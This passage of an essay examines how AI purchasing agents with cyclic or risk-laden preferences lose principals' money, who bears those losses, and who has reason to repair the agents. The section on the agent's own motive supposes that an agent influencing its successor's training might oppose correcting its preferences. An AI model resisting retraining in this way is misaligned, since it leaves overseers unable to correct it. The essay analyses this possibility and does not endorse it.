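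A coherent substitute requires the agent to reverse at least one of her preferences, and there are three ways to reverse exactly one:

- Ranking A first, then B, then C keeps her on A for nothing and ignores her preference for C over A.
- Ranking C first, then A, then B moves her once and ignores her preference for B over C.
- Ranking B first, then C, then A moves her twice and ignores her preference for A over B.

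All three rankings are coherent, so coherence can't be the reason for picking one of them. The agent could drop the principal's weakest preference. If she would pay $200 to fly on C instead of A, $60 for A instead of B, and $45 for B instead of C, the agent would ignore her preference for B over C, book her on C, and make no further switches. This is a sensible repair, but it assumes that the agent knows these figures and that she agrees the strongest preferences should win. A trustee with wide discretion may have the authority to make that decision for her, but a booking agent usually doesn't.

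### One user or all of them

Few people's preferences form a cycle as neat as this one. More often, the way people treat a single risk conflicts with the way they treat many similar risks together. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, uses this conflict to develop what she calls the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent that can't bear responsibility acts as a proxy for some human, but it is often unclear for whom. It could stand in for a "low-level" agent, such as the user or the person who used to make the decision, or for a "high-level" agent, such as the designer or regulator, who decides the behavior of many such systems.

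Her main example is an automated rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At Accident 1 the team will certainly save one person. At Accident 2 it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Every life counts equally and nothing else differs. The centre may face this choice once, or a designer may have to decide a hundred independent cases in advance, making the same choice in each.

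| | Accident 1 | Accident 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One case | 1 saved for certain | 1.5 saved on average, 50% chance of nobody |
| 100 cases | 100 saved for certain | 150 saved on average, less than a 0.5% chance of fewer than 100 |

Thoma thinks many people would choose Accident 1 in the single case, and that doing so is neither irrational nor immoral. But always choosing Accident 1 across a hundred cases seems far too cautious, because the chance that always going to Accident 2 would save fewer people is only about 1 in 2,300.

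Her second example has the same structure. A self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. Many people would stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, staying kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. The chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is only about 0.7%.

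Thoma discusses a similar case from the economist Paul Samuelson and says that being cautious about one such risk while accepting the whole series is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. To conform to the theory, a person could become bolder about single risks or more cautious about the series. As with the flights, consistency alone does not determine which attitude should change.

In Thoma's cases, though, neither the user nor the designer is inconsistent, because the user faces only a single case and the designer faces only the whole series. Their preferences conflict only when someone has to choose one setting for the software. In a shorter piece on the same problem, Thoma says of the designer's difficulty, "We can't do both." Developers have mostly chosen already, perhaps without noticing, because the standard method is to write an objective function, which scores how well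 each outcome meets the system's goals, and then build the system to maximise the expected score. If every life adds the same amount to the score, the system will always go to Accident 2. It will do so even if the chance of saving three people falls to 34%, because an expected 1.02 lives saved is still more than one.

Both answers to the moral proxy problem have drawbacks. If the software copies the user's caution, more people will almost certainly die overall. If it follows the designer's view, it will often save nobody when it could have saved someone, and it will make choices that users would not have made. Users would not agree to a common rule for mutual benefit, because the outcomes are independent and a cautious user's own prospects stay the same whatever the other systems do. Thoma leaves open which perspective to choose and allows that the answer may vary with the context.

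The designer's case is weaker when the riskier option is only slightly better. At a 34% chance of saving three, a hundred trips to Accident 2 would save 102 people on average, but would have about a 46% chance of saving fewer than a hundred. It would take more than 30,000 trips to bring the chance of saving fewer than one person per trip below 0.5%.

It also matters whose total it is. A regulator responsible for every rescue can reasonably add up the lives. But suppose 10,000 users each have an agent that must choose between a certain £100 and a 50% chance of £300. If every agent gambles, the users receive about £1.5 million between them instead of £1 million, but about 5,000 of them get nothing. No user receives the larger total, and none asked their agent to maximise it. If instead one client's agent makes hundreds of small bets a year from her account, she bears the combined result. As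 Thoma acknowledges, someone who often faces similar risks may have reason to be risk-neutral about each one. Her agent can then argue for less caution by pointing to her own money, without taking the designer's point of view.

### Which attitude to risk to adopt for someone else

Samuelson's pattern may not need correcting. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, defends a theory on which rational people can differ in how much weight they give to the worse possibilities. Expected utility theory weights a benefit by its probability p, whereas Buchak's theory weights it by r(p), where r is the person's risk function. In one of her examples, a cautious person has r(p) = p².

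For this person, a 50% chance of saving three is worth 0.5² × 3 = 0.75 lives, so she prefers to save one for certain. If she evaluates the hundred cases as a single gamble, always going to Accident 2 is worth about 141 lives to her, compared with 100 for always saving the one. Squaring the probabilities is equivalent to valuing a gamble at the average of the worse of two independent plays. One risk function therefore produces both attitudes that seemed to conflict. But an agent that applied it to each case in isolation would save exactly 100 people, although she would prefer it to take the risk every time. The standing order about flights went wrong in a similar way, because the agent copied her attitude correctly but applied it to one choice at a time.

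Often the agent doesn't know its principal's attitude to risk. Buchak imagines an acquaintance whose sore shoulder is equally likely to be caused by a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle.

| | Muscle spasm | Pulled muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Apply heat | relief | intense pain |
| Apply ice | moderate pain | mild pain |

It would be reasonable for him to choose either for himself. Buchak thinks you should still choose ice for him, whatever you would choose for yourself, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. She derives her Risk Principle from such cases. It says that you should choose as the other person would if you know his attitude to risk, and otherwise use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She favors caution because you owe a stronger justification to someone who ends up badly off, and "it might have been a spasm" would be a weak one to give a man in agony.

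Thoma's companion article, *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), reports that philosophers disagree with both halves of this principle. Luc Bovens thinks it can be reasonable to choose more cautiously for people than they would for themselves, even when you know what they would choose. Hecht objects to the cautious default, arguing that a gamble may be permissible when it offers someone a chance of reaching a minimally decent life. For example, a safe gain of $20 is little use to a client who has $600 and needs $1,000 to avoid eviction.

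The article divides the possible views into three: an agent may be free to use any rational attitude to risk, may have to use one particular attitude whoever the principal is, or may have to defer to the principal's own attitude. Thoma argues that the case for deference depends on why the principal is cautious. Some people dislike exposure to risk in itself, so an agent that gambles for them and wins has still deprived them of something they value. Others are cautious only as a way of getting what they want. If the gamble pays off, they have lost nothing, and it is less clear that the agent had to be as cautious as they are.

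The same distinction applies to the flights. If the client's one-hour rule is only a quick way to find a comfortable journey, the agent can replace it with a better way and still serve her ends. But if she really minds an early start only when it takes away more than an hour of sleep, the rule is part of what she wants, and replacing it changes her ends.

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán apply the three views to software in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), a set of papers written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities and funded by OpenAI. They distinguish proxy agents, which represent a user and should copy her attitude to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, for which the developer sets the attitude and the user picks from a menu. An assistant that sends emails in her name is more like a proxy, while a retirement fund is more like a tool.

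They also describe a principal with two conflicting attitudes. A client wants safe investments now and also wants to be sure of having enough at retirement. The safe investments will probably leave her with less, so an adviser has to choose which wish to defer to. In their example from the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 would have grown to $389,519 in a conservative portfolio and to $892,028 in an aggressive one. The largest loss along the way would have been 14% in the conservative portfolio and 44.4% in the aggressive one. The rule "do as the client would" doesn't settle which portfolio the adviser should buy. Buchak's principle doesn't either, because it assumes that the client has one attitude for the adviser to know.

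Developers have options between copying the user and overruling her. Those that Clatterbuck and colleagues list include deference with guardrails, in which the system follows the user's attitude unless it is unreasonable. The guardrail helps when a user wants her car to cut across lanes of traffic. It helps less with the investor or the traveller, because each of their preferences is reasonable on its own and only the combination causes trouble.

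### Correcting the principal or warning her

An agent that cares about the client has a good reason to tell her about the $120 loss, because she would object to it whichever flight she ends up preferring. But the money pump gives the agent no reason to pick a flight for her, because giving up any one of her three preferences would have broken the cycle. An agent that keeps her on A without telling her saves her the fees but also denies her a switch to C that she would have paid $200 for.

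When the agent can't reach the principal, it can reasonably do a little more than warn her. It can pause after the first switch and hold the seat on C until she answers. She may lose the seat on B as a result, but she can decide for herself how to resolve the inconsistency in her preferences.

The principal may hear the warning and repeat the order. Gustafsson would still call her preferences irrational, but she now knows what the order may cost, and it is her money. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency, but doesn't have to help him do it. A booking agent could likewise carry out the order or decline to make further switches. Secretly following a different ranking would be paternalistic, since it would interfere with her plans for her own good without her consent. They think an extreme enough case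 could justify such interference, but losing $120 in change fees is not that extreme.

The agent has grounds to correct her if she has asked it to. If she said "get me there rested, and work out the details", replacing the one-hour rule is part of the agent's job. Its authority then comes from her instruction, and the money pump only shows that the rule needs replacing.

All this assumes that the agent cares about the client's money or interests. If it cares only about following orders, her loss gives it no reason even to warn her, so she has to include that in the order. She could tell it to check with her before paying a second change fee. It would then stop on flight C, having spent $40.

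## Whether a principal's losses would make the agent coherent

The traveller can limit her losses with one extra instruction and keep her cyclic preferences. The forecast that losses will make advanced AI systems coherent holds only if someone has both a reason and the means to correct the preferences themselves, and often no one has both when the agent spends someone else's money.

### The argument about advanced AI

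The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out a version of the prediction for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are at least roughly as capable as humans at cognitive tasks. It has three premises:

1. For each axiom of expected utility theory, someone could lead an agent that violates it through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss.
2. AGI will not be exploitable in this way.
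3. Knowing that AGI behaves as if it maximised expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

The first two premises imply that AGI will satisfy the axioms, and so will behave as if it maximised expected utility, whatever calculations it performs. The first premise fails for continuity, since nobody has found a full money pump against violations of it. Bales thinks there may be ways around this, such as adopting continuity as a simplifying assumption. His objections to the second premise matter more here.

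The case for that premise is that developers work hard to make their systems capable. They keep and improve the most capable systems, drop the rest, and use AI to improve the training of new ones. If exploitability makes a system less capable, this effort should reduce it. Bales accepts that the effort will probably make AGI less exploitable than it would otherwise be, but doubts that it will remove exploitability.

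One reason is that successful organisations seem to tolerate it. Suppose the three directors of a company rank three plans as follows.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Each director's preferences are coherent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Many boards still decide by majority vote despite fierce competition between companies. Bales infers that being exploitable does them little harm in practice, or that majority voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. He makes a similar point about democracies, where one government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X.

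Bales calls these examples suggestive but not decisive. The board is particularly relevant because its directors mostly spend other people's money. The shareholders bear the losses and can replace the directors, but three new directors who vote by majority could also have cyclic preferences as a group. The board could also protect the shareholders by refusing to reopen a decision once it has voted. This would stop it from going round the cycle, but its preferences would still be incoherent.

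### Costs and benefits of repair

An exploitable preference causes no loss until someone exploits it, which requires knowing about the preference, wanting to exploit it and being in a position to. If an AI system has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can money-pump the system. Bales notes that ordinary events could also lead an agent round a cycle without anyone planning it, but he thinks this justifies protection only against the sequences that are likely to arise.

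This objection is weaker when many people use copies of one agent. A broker who discovers the purchasing agent's cyclic preferences while dealing with one client can try the same offers on every other client, and he can profit from small fees if there are enough accounts.

A coherent agent can still be exploited in other ways. Bales mentions fraudsters, who feed people false information, and investors, who profit from those who know less about the market. A broker who cannot money-pump a coherent purchasing agent may still be able to cheat it with a false invoice. If false invoices cost the client $10,000 a year and cyclic swaps cost it $300, a developer with time to fix only one problem should fix the invoices.

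Bales counts such lost opportunities among the drawbacks of repair. He also points out that maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable for an agent that distinguishes enough possible states of the world. The agent can use a coarser description of the world or settle for an approximation, but each option has a drawback.

Repair may be unattractive to the agent itself for another reason. Suppose the purchasing agent can influence the training of its successor, and makes the successor coherent by having it prefer A to C. The successor will pay to get A instead of C, which the original agent considers a worse result because it prefers C. Whichever preference the original agent reverses, a coherent successor will sometimes act against what the original agent wanted. Bales assumes that the agent cares about which supplier gets the contract whether or not it makes the choice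 itself.

His final, weaker prediction is that the pressure to avoid exploitation will push AGI towards coherence, especially in situations that it is likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. AI Impacts similarly concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence but no guarantee of it.

### The agent's own motive

When an agent pays from its client's account, the less it cares about the client's money, the less reason it has to repair itself. Suppose the client has an avoidable loss of $3,000 a year, and the agent would count the effort of retraining a successor as a loss of 10. If the agent's concern weight, λ, is 0.01, it counts the client's loss as 30 and would make the effort. If λ is 0.001, it counts the client's loss as only 3 and would not.

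If λ is zero, the agent is indifferent to the client's money and gains nothing from saving the client's fees. It still has the reason Bales describes for opposing the repair, because its successor would choose A in cases where the current agent prefers C. So the agent may have a motive to keep its cycle and none to remove it, unless the cycle also worsens something it cares about, such as delivery time.

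The client, by contrast, wants to save the fees and usually doesn't care whether the agent's successor still prefers C to A. This removes one of Bales's reasons to expect that repair won't be worthwhile. That reason still applies if the agent copied its preferences from the client, because the client would then have to give up a preference of its own.

### From a loss to a repair

AI Impacts asks how coherence arguments would affect an AI system at all, since an argument cannot change anything by itself. If the agent doesn't mind the loss, the change has to come from someone else, and four conditions have to hold:

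- Someone notices the loss.
- They trace it to incoherence, and not to high prices, bad luck or the agent's indifference to money.
- They can change the agent.
- They gain by changing it.

The user, deployer and developer of an AI agent each meet some of these conditions more easily than others.

| | User | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the loss | sees her own account, but may overlook small fees | can compare many accounts if it keeps records | may never see the accounts |
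| Traces it to incoherence | has only a few trades to go on | can look for repeated swaps across users | can test how the agent ranks each pair of options |
| Can change the agent | can change her instructions or stop using it | can add rules or choose another model | can retrain it |
| Gains by changing it | saves her own money | gains if it pays refunds or would lose customers | gains if deployers would leave or claim compensation |

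Repair is easier when one company both develops and deploys the model, because the department that receives the complaints can talk to the one that trains the model. When the companies are separate, the deployer may know about the loss but be unable to change the model's training, and the developer may never hear about the loss.

A principal who notices a loss still has to trace its cause. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. A record of her instructions would show what she authorised, but not how the agent ranks the options. According to the software company TinyFish, the card networks' public dispute guides also have no standard for submitting a trace of the agent's decision as evidence. To find a cycle in the agent's preferences, someone has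 to offer it each swap in both directions, and a person disputing a $40 charge has little reason to do that.

A developer could also remove the cycle without hearing about any loss. If it trains the agent on simulated purchases and scores it partly on how much money is left at the end, needless swaps lower the score. The argument for Bales's second premise relies on this kind of effort. He expects such training to produce coherent behaviour mainly in situations that resemble the training. An agent that learned not to waste money on simulated groceries might still waste it on freight contracts.

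### When repair is worth the cost

A simple inequality shows how the conditions combine. It is only an illustration and does not come from the literature. Let L be the total loss that a repair would prevent, s the share of that loss borne by the party able to make the repair, and q the chance that this party notices the loss and traces it to its cause. Let K be the cost of the repair, including the cost of looking for the fault, which the party pays even if it finds nothing. The party has a financial reason to act if

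s × q × L > K

Suppose a travel company offers a hotel-booking agent to 20,000 users and can retrain it. The agent has cyclic preferences between hotels, so it sometimes pays cancellation fees to move a user from one hotel to another and eventually back to the first. Over the time the company expects to use the agent, this costs the average user $15, so the users' total loss, L, is $300,000. Searching for the fault and retraining the agent would cost $30,000, and the search has a 20% chance of success.

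If the users bear the whole loss, the company has no financial reason to pay for a repair. The users together would gain 0.2 × $300,000 = $60,000 on average from a $30,000 repair. But each user would gain only $3 and can't retrain the agent anyway, so nobody makes the repair.

If the company reimburses every user in full, its share is 1. It then expects to save $60,000 by spending $30,000, so it should make the repair. It would break even on the repair if it reimbursed half the loss.

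In practice, a refund policy covers only the users who notice the fees and claim. If those users account for 30% of the loss, the company expects a repair to save it 0.3 × 0.2 × $300,000 = $18,000, which is less than the repair costs. But several hundred complaints about bookings that ended at the original hotel would also make the cause easier to find. If the complaints raise the repair's chance of success from 20% to 50%, the expected saving rises to $45,000, and the repair becomes worthwhile even though the company still pays for only 30% of the loss.

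| Arrangement | Company's share of the loss | Chance of finding the cause | Expected saving to the company | Worth $30,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users bear everything | 0 | 20% | $0 | no |
| Company reimburses everyone | 1 | 20% | $60,000 | yes |
| Company reimburses 30% of the loss | 0.3 | 20% | $18,000 | no |
| The same, with informative complaints | 0.3 | 50% | $45,000 | yes |

Lost customers can have the same effect as refunds. If users who discover the fees cancel subscriptions worth $150,000, the company loses half as much as the users did, without paying any compensation. This depends on users blaming the agent, which they are less likely to do if each loses only $15.

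The company's share can also be negative. If the hotels pay the company 5% of every cancellation fee, it earns $15,000 from the cycle and would lose that income by repairing the agent. OpenAI had a milder incentive of this kind in 2025. The Mobile Indian's *OpenAI Announces Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, Parental Controls Also Debut* reports that merchants paid OpenAI a small fee for each purchase completed through ChatGPT, and that the fee did not influence which products ChatGPT recommended. OpenAI has since dropped Instant Checkout. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI took no cut of purchases when it launched a new payment feature, ChatGPT Wallet, in November 2026.

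### Pay tied to results

Employers often give a human agent a share of the result so that she has a reason to care about the principal's money. Suppose a human buyer is indifferent to the client's money but values each dollar of her own at 0.1. The client offers her a bonus of 5% of whatever remains in the packaging budget. Every dollar in fees now costs her five cents, so her λ for the client's money rises from zero to 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. If she prefers each supplier to the one before it in the cycle by a margin of 2, she will refuse any fee above $400. Without the bonus, she would pay any fee.

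She still has cyclic preferences, and a broker can still charge her client up to $1,200 for a full cycle. But up to $60 of that now comes out of her bonus, so the client's fees are now a loss by her own standards. This gives her a motive to look for the fault, and if she doesn't, Gustafsson's argument applies to her choices about the client's money.

The same kind of bonus can expose the client to the Dutch book on the dock strike, which an indifferent buyer had no reason to enter. If the buyer is 51% confident of each outcome, receives 5% of the client's gains and covers 5% of its losses, she will buy both contracts at $509. She expects to make five cents on each, but together they lose the client $18, of which she has to cover 90 cents. A client should check the buyer's forecasts before introducing such a bonus.

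A software agent has no bank account, so the client can't pay it a bonus. Instead, the developer can reward it in training for saving the client's money, which may raise its λ, or the client can tie the vendor's fee to the savings. A vendor that received 10% of the savings on the hotel bookings would expect to gain only 0.1 × 0.2 × $300,000 = $6,000 from the repair, which is less than the repair's $30,000 cost.

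### Agency law and liability

Under the common law of agency, a human buyer owes her principal duties of loyalty, obedience and reasonable care. If she breaches them, a court can order her to compensate the principal, which makes the principal's loss partly her own. An AI agent has no assets and nobody can sue it, so any compensation must come from a person or a company.

Kolt (2026) applies agency law and the economic theory of principals and agents to AI agents. He argues that the usual remedies of incentive design, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions and operate at unprecedented speed and scale. In the hotel example, uninterpretable decisions would lower q, the chance of finding the cause. Speed and scale would raise L, because the agent could charge thousands of accounts before anyone looked. A larger loss strengthens the motive to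 repair the agent, but only for a party that bears some of it. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support principles including visibility and liability.

For now, US law leaves much of the loss with users and merchants. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* sets out three sets of rules:

- For electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account, Regulation E presumes that a payment was authorised if the consumer gave the agent her credentials, even if the agent went beyond what she intended.
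- For consumer credit cards, Regulation Z treats a payment as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority. The consumer can still dispute goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and the merchant usually bears that loss.
- For commercial payment orders and wire transfers, a payment generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

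According to Mondaq, these rules largely settle disputes between users and banks, but not disputes between users and the companies that provide their agents. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) is more cautious about disputes with banks, because regulators have not yet applied the definitions to AI agents.

Chargeflow, which sells dispute services to merchants, also reports that Visa's rules of October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for what a registered agent provider does, as if she had paid herself. The rules set no separate procedure for disputes about agents. Target adopted a similar position in March 2026. Thubron explains in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that Target's terms treat purchases by an authorised shopping agent as authorised by the customer, who can still return the goods under the ordinary policy.

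Terms that make the consumer alone liable have limits. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* cites the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most US states have adopted. Under the act, a user may be able to escape a contract if the system gave her no way to prevent or correct an error, and a company's terms cannot remove this protection. Linklaters adds that product liability, negligence and breach of contract could all apply to an agent's mistaken purchases. These rules could shift part of the loss to a developer or deployer, but a company deciding today whether to spend $30,000 on a repair has little basis for estimating its share.

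American Express has promised something closer to full reimbursement. Under the terms it published in *The next generation of commerce*, it will cover eligible US cardholders for errors by registered AI agents. The agent must have sent American Express a purchase intent that the cardholder authenticated, the purchase must deviate from that intent, and the cardholder must first try to return the goods where possible. Claims may fail if the intent was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product. The protection is still planned, and the company can change its terms.

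### Who pays and who can repair

These rules often assign the loss to someone who cannot retrain the agent.

| Who bears the loss | Typical case | What they can do about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| User | an authorised purchase that she can't return or successfully dispute | change its instructions or stop using it |
| Merchant | a return or a successful dispute | refuse orders from agents |
| Card issuer | an authenticated payment that the cardholder says was fraudulent, or an error under the American Express plan | limit or suspend payments by agents |
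| Agent's provider | a claim under its contract or a court judgment | change or replace the agent |

Merchants and card issuers could still pressure the provider. Visa can disqualify an agent provider from its programme, and Engadget reports that Delta and United Airlines have banned purchases by agents. A provider that expects to lose access to a large market has a reason to investigate even if it never pays a refund. But a ban on all agents, coherent or not, gives a provider no reason to repair its own agent.

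Losses from a money pump are especially hard to pass on, because every step can be a legitimate purchase. Suppose a user tells her agent to keep her booked into a comfortable hotel near the conference. It moves her from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, and pays a cancellation fee each time. Each hotel fits her instruction and charges the price it advertised. She would probably have no claim under the American Express terms for any one booking, because none deviates from her stated intent, and the fault is visible only across all three.

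She could avoid this by stating an intent about the whole series, such as spending no more than $50 on cancellations. The second or third fee would then break her instruction and might support a claim. But the claim would be about the broken limit, so the provider could satisfy her by enforcing the limit next time, without finding out why its agent kept moving her.

The amounts at stake are probably still small. Fortune (2026) reported in April that American Express executive Luke Gebb said there had probably been as many press releases about such commerce as transactions. If agents make few purchases, L is low, and even full liability may not justify much work on their preferences.

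### Caps, approvals and replacement

A principal who wants to stop losing money has cheaper options than repairing the agent. In the hotel example, suppose the travel company reimburses everyone and adds a rule that allows only one paid change per trip. The rule costs $5,000 and prevents 90% of the loss, or $270,000. The company needs to notice that cancellation fees are high but doesn't need to find out why.

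Once the rule is in place, only $30,000 of the loss remains, so searching for the fault, which still costs $30,000 and has a 20% chance of success, saves only $6,000 on average. Full reimbursement gave the company a good reason to repair the agent, but the cheap rule removes that reason. The agent's preferences remain cyclic and could cause losses again if the company lifts the rule or another company uses the same model without it.

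Suppose the rule also blocks second changes worth $200,000 to users, for example because a meeting moved across town. Repairing the agent and lifting the rule would then be worth 0.2 × ($30,000 + $200,000) = $46,000 on average, again more than $30,000. But the company's refunds cover only fees, not the value of changes that never happened. It will count the $200,000 only if frustrated users leave or it cares about them for some other reason. Repair is most likely when crude limits block valuable purchases and whoever can repair the agent also bears that loss.

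Payment companies have mostly begun with limits and approvals. Visa offers network-level controls and purchase instructions that the consumer approves, and American Express plans to let cardholders manage spending controls in its app. ChatGPT Wallet requires the user to review the items and total, then approve each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases within set spending limits, product categories or time periods.

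Approving purchases one at a time does not reliably stop a money pump. An agent might recommend that a user pay $40 to switch her booking from A to C because C is closer to the conference. Later it recommends B because B is quieter, and then A because A is cheaper. She may approve all three changes without remembering where she started, and her approvals then become evidence that she authorised each charge. An approval screen would protect her better if it showed the original booking and the total she had already spent on changes.

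A client who keeps replacing agents that lose money may still end up with an incoherent one, because the client is selecting for small losses, and an incoherent agent can sometimes keep its losses small. Suppose one agent has coherent preferences but doesn't care about the client's money, and overpays suppliers by $5,000 a year. Another has cyclic preferences but cares enough about the money to refuse all but the smallest fees, and loses $60 a year. A client who compares only the losses will dismiss the first agent and keep the second.

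## What has been observed when people and AI systems spend others' money

A buyer whose inconsistent choices lose her own money might learn from the loss, but she might not if the money is a client's. Most of the evidence about such learning comes from people choosing for themselves.

### Preference reversals

Many studies have found that people often choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they turned down, which is called a preference reversal. In one recorded interview, a subject preferred Bet B to Bet A but valued A at 550 points and B at 400. When the experimenter pressed the subject to lower the price of A, the subject objected that this wouldn't be right.

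The experimenter then proposed a money pump. At those prices, the experimenter could sell the subject Bet A for 550 points, swap it for Bet B, and buy B back for 400. The subject would end up with no bet and 150 fewer points, and the experimenter could repeat the trades.

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, reported that preference reversals subside when the experiment is simpler and more like a market. Later experiments used an auction in which the second-best bid set the price and bidders saw the result immediately. In the first round, subjects still reversed their preferences, whether or not they had money at stake. By the fifth, their bids generally agreed with their choices. Subjects who priced the bets individually had similar results to the auction subjects in the first round but different results in the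 fifth, so repetition alone doesn't seem to explain the change.

Reversals also disappeared when subjects watched a series of lotteries play out before making any decisions, so they became consistent without first losing money on their inconsistency. If that holds outside the laboratory, a buyer could learn from seeing how trades turn out, even when the client pays for them. But she has to see the results, and a client who looks only at a monthly total can't tell her much about individual trades.

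### Loss aversion with someone else's money

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion*, tested whether it weakens when the loss falls on another person. Their 668 subjects, drawn at random from the Danish population, each made 40 choices between a relatively safe lottery and a riskier one. Each lottery had two equally likely outcomes. Some subjects chose for themselves, some for another participant, and some for both at once. A fourth group made hypothetical, unpaid choices.

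When no loss was possible, people chose the same way for others as for themselves. On the tables with possible losses, those choosing for themselves picked the safe lottery 10.71 times on average, compared with 9.85 for those choosing for another person. Andersson, Holm and colleagues' *Online appendix* uses a statistical model to estimate loss aversion from these choices, on a scale where 1 means that gains and losses count equally. The estimate was 0.424 lower for people choosing for someone else. In a simpler version of the model, it was 1.75 for men under 35 choosing for themselves and 1.34 for men under 35 choosing for someone else.

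The evidence for this drop is weaker than it appears from the model. A rank test that compares the numbers of safe choices without the model gives a p-value of 0.107, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in nine if there were no real difference. Füllbrunn and Luhan raise this objection and add that a later team found the effect only when it used the same model as Andersson and colleagues.

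Füllbrunn and Luhan ran a simpler test with 142 participants in the Netherlands and Germany. Each participant accepted or rejected six lotteries with a prize of €6 and a possible loss that rose from €2 to €7.

| Who bears the result | Change in the loss-aversion figure (Andersson and colleagues) | Largest loss the median participant accepted (Füllbrunn and Luhan) |
|---|---|---|
| The person choosing | baseline | €4 |
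| The person choosing and someone else | −0.383 | €4 |
| Only someone else | −0.424 | €5 |
| Nobody | −0.379 | not tested |

Both teams found less loss aversion when only someone else could lose. They disagree about shared losses, which matters to a client considering whether to give a buyer a stake in the result. According to Füllbrunn and Luhan, people who share the loss are as cautious as people who bear it alone. In the Danish data, people who shared the loss were about as loss averse as people who had nothing at stake themselves. The drop in loss aversion may have little to do with acting for another person, since the Danish data show a drop nearly as large for hypothetical choices, where nobody could lose anything.

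### Whether the choices were less consistent

People who are less loss averse are not necessarily more consistent. Someone who chooses at random can weigh gains and losses equally on average, but her choices are less consistent than those of someone who always gives losses one and a half times the weight of gains.

Both experiments contain some evidence about consistency. Füllbrunn and Luhan's lotteries differ only in the size of the loss, so anyone who accepts a possible loss of €5 should also accept one of €3. Six of the 53 people who chose for themselves (11%) broke this pattern, as did five of the 40 who chose for others (12.5%). With groups this small, the true difference could be more than ten percentage points in either direction.

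Andersson and colleagues estimated how erratic their subjects' choices were. In one version of their model, each person has some chance of ignoring the lotteries and picking at random. That chance was 3.5 percentage points higher for people choosing for others, with a standard error of 3.4 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of about ten points. Age and scores on reasoning tests had much clearer effects on how erratic people were.

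Removing the personal loss had no detectable effect on consistency in either experiment. However, neither team led anyone through a cycle of trades, and a buyer who makes few random errors could still have cyclic preferences.

Researchers have more often studied how much risk people take when deciding for others. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants. Overall, people took 0.009 standard deviations more risk for others than for themselves, which is practically no difference. But they took 0.554 standard deviations more risk for others in decisions about relationships, and 0.267 less in medical decisions.

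Financial decisions showed no overall difference either, but the results varied with what people could gain or lose.

| Financial choices | Number of effect sizes | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains only | 24 | 0.163 | −0.003 to 0.328 |
| Losses only | 12 | −0.264 | −0.507 to −0.022 |
| Gains with a possible loss | 18 | −0.020 | −0.202 to 0.162 |

People usually avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. In these studies, both tendencies were weaker when people chose for someone else, although the result for gains is borderline. This could make their choices more consistent in Ramsey's sense. An experimenter can often describe the same outcome as either a gain or a loss, and someone who reacts less to the description is less likely to value the same option differently. But the comparison pools different gambles from different studies, so it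 doesn't show that any individual became more consistent.

The last row is also evidence against the findings of the two loss-aversion experiments. Most of their lotteries offered a gain with a possible loss, and across 18 effect sizes for choices of that kind, people took no more risk for others than for themselves.

Who receives the money may affect how much risk people take. *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* reports that cautious people took more risk for a stranger and risk-seeking people took less, but that neither group changed when choosing for a friend. The larger analysis found no clear effect of this kind for financial decisions. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making*, found a shift in the opposite direction, with participants more cautious with others' gains than with their own, but only when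 they learned the odds from experience rather than from a description.

Accountability may matter more than whose money it is. Batteux and colleagues cite an investment experiment in which people took more risk with others' money, but not when they were accountable for their choices. A client can usually ask a buyer to explain a decision, but most of these experiments paired strangers who never met. The sums were also small, with real payments usually below ten dollars, pounds or euros. These experiments therefore don't show how a fund manager treats a pension.

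### A language model in a casino

A large language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then picking one. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that this method makes a model exploitable. He derives this from assumed probabilities and does not report any trades that a model made.

Suppose a model considers two incompatible claims, such as A, that the next dock strike starts in June, and B, that it starts in July. The model's training supports three different opinions about how likely A and B are. Each opinion is coherent, because its probability for "A or B" is the sum of its probabilities for A and B.

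| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
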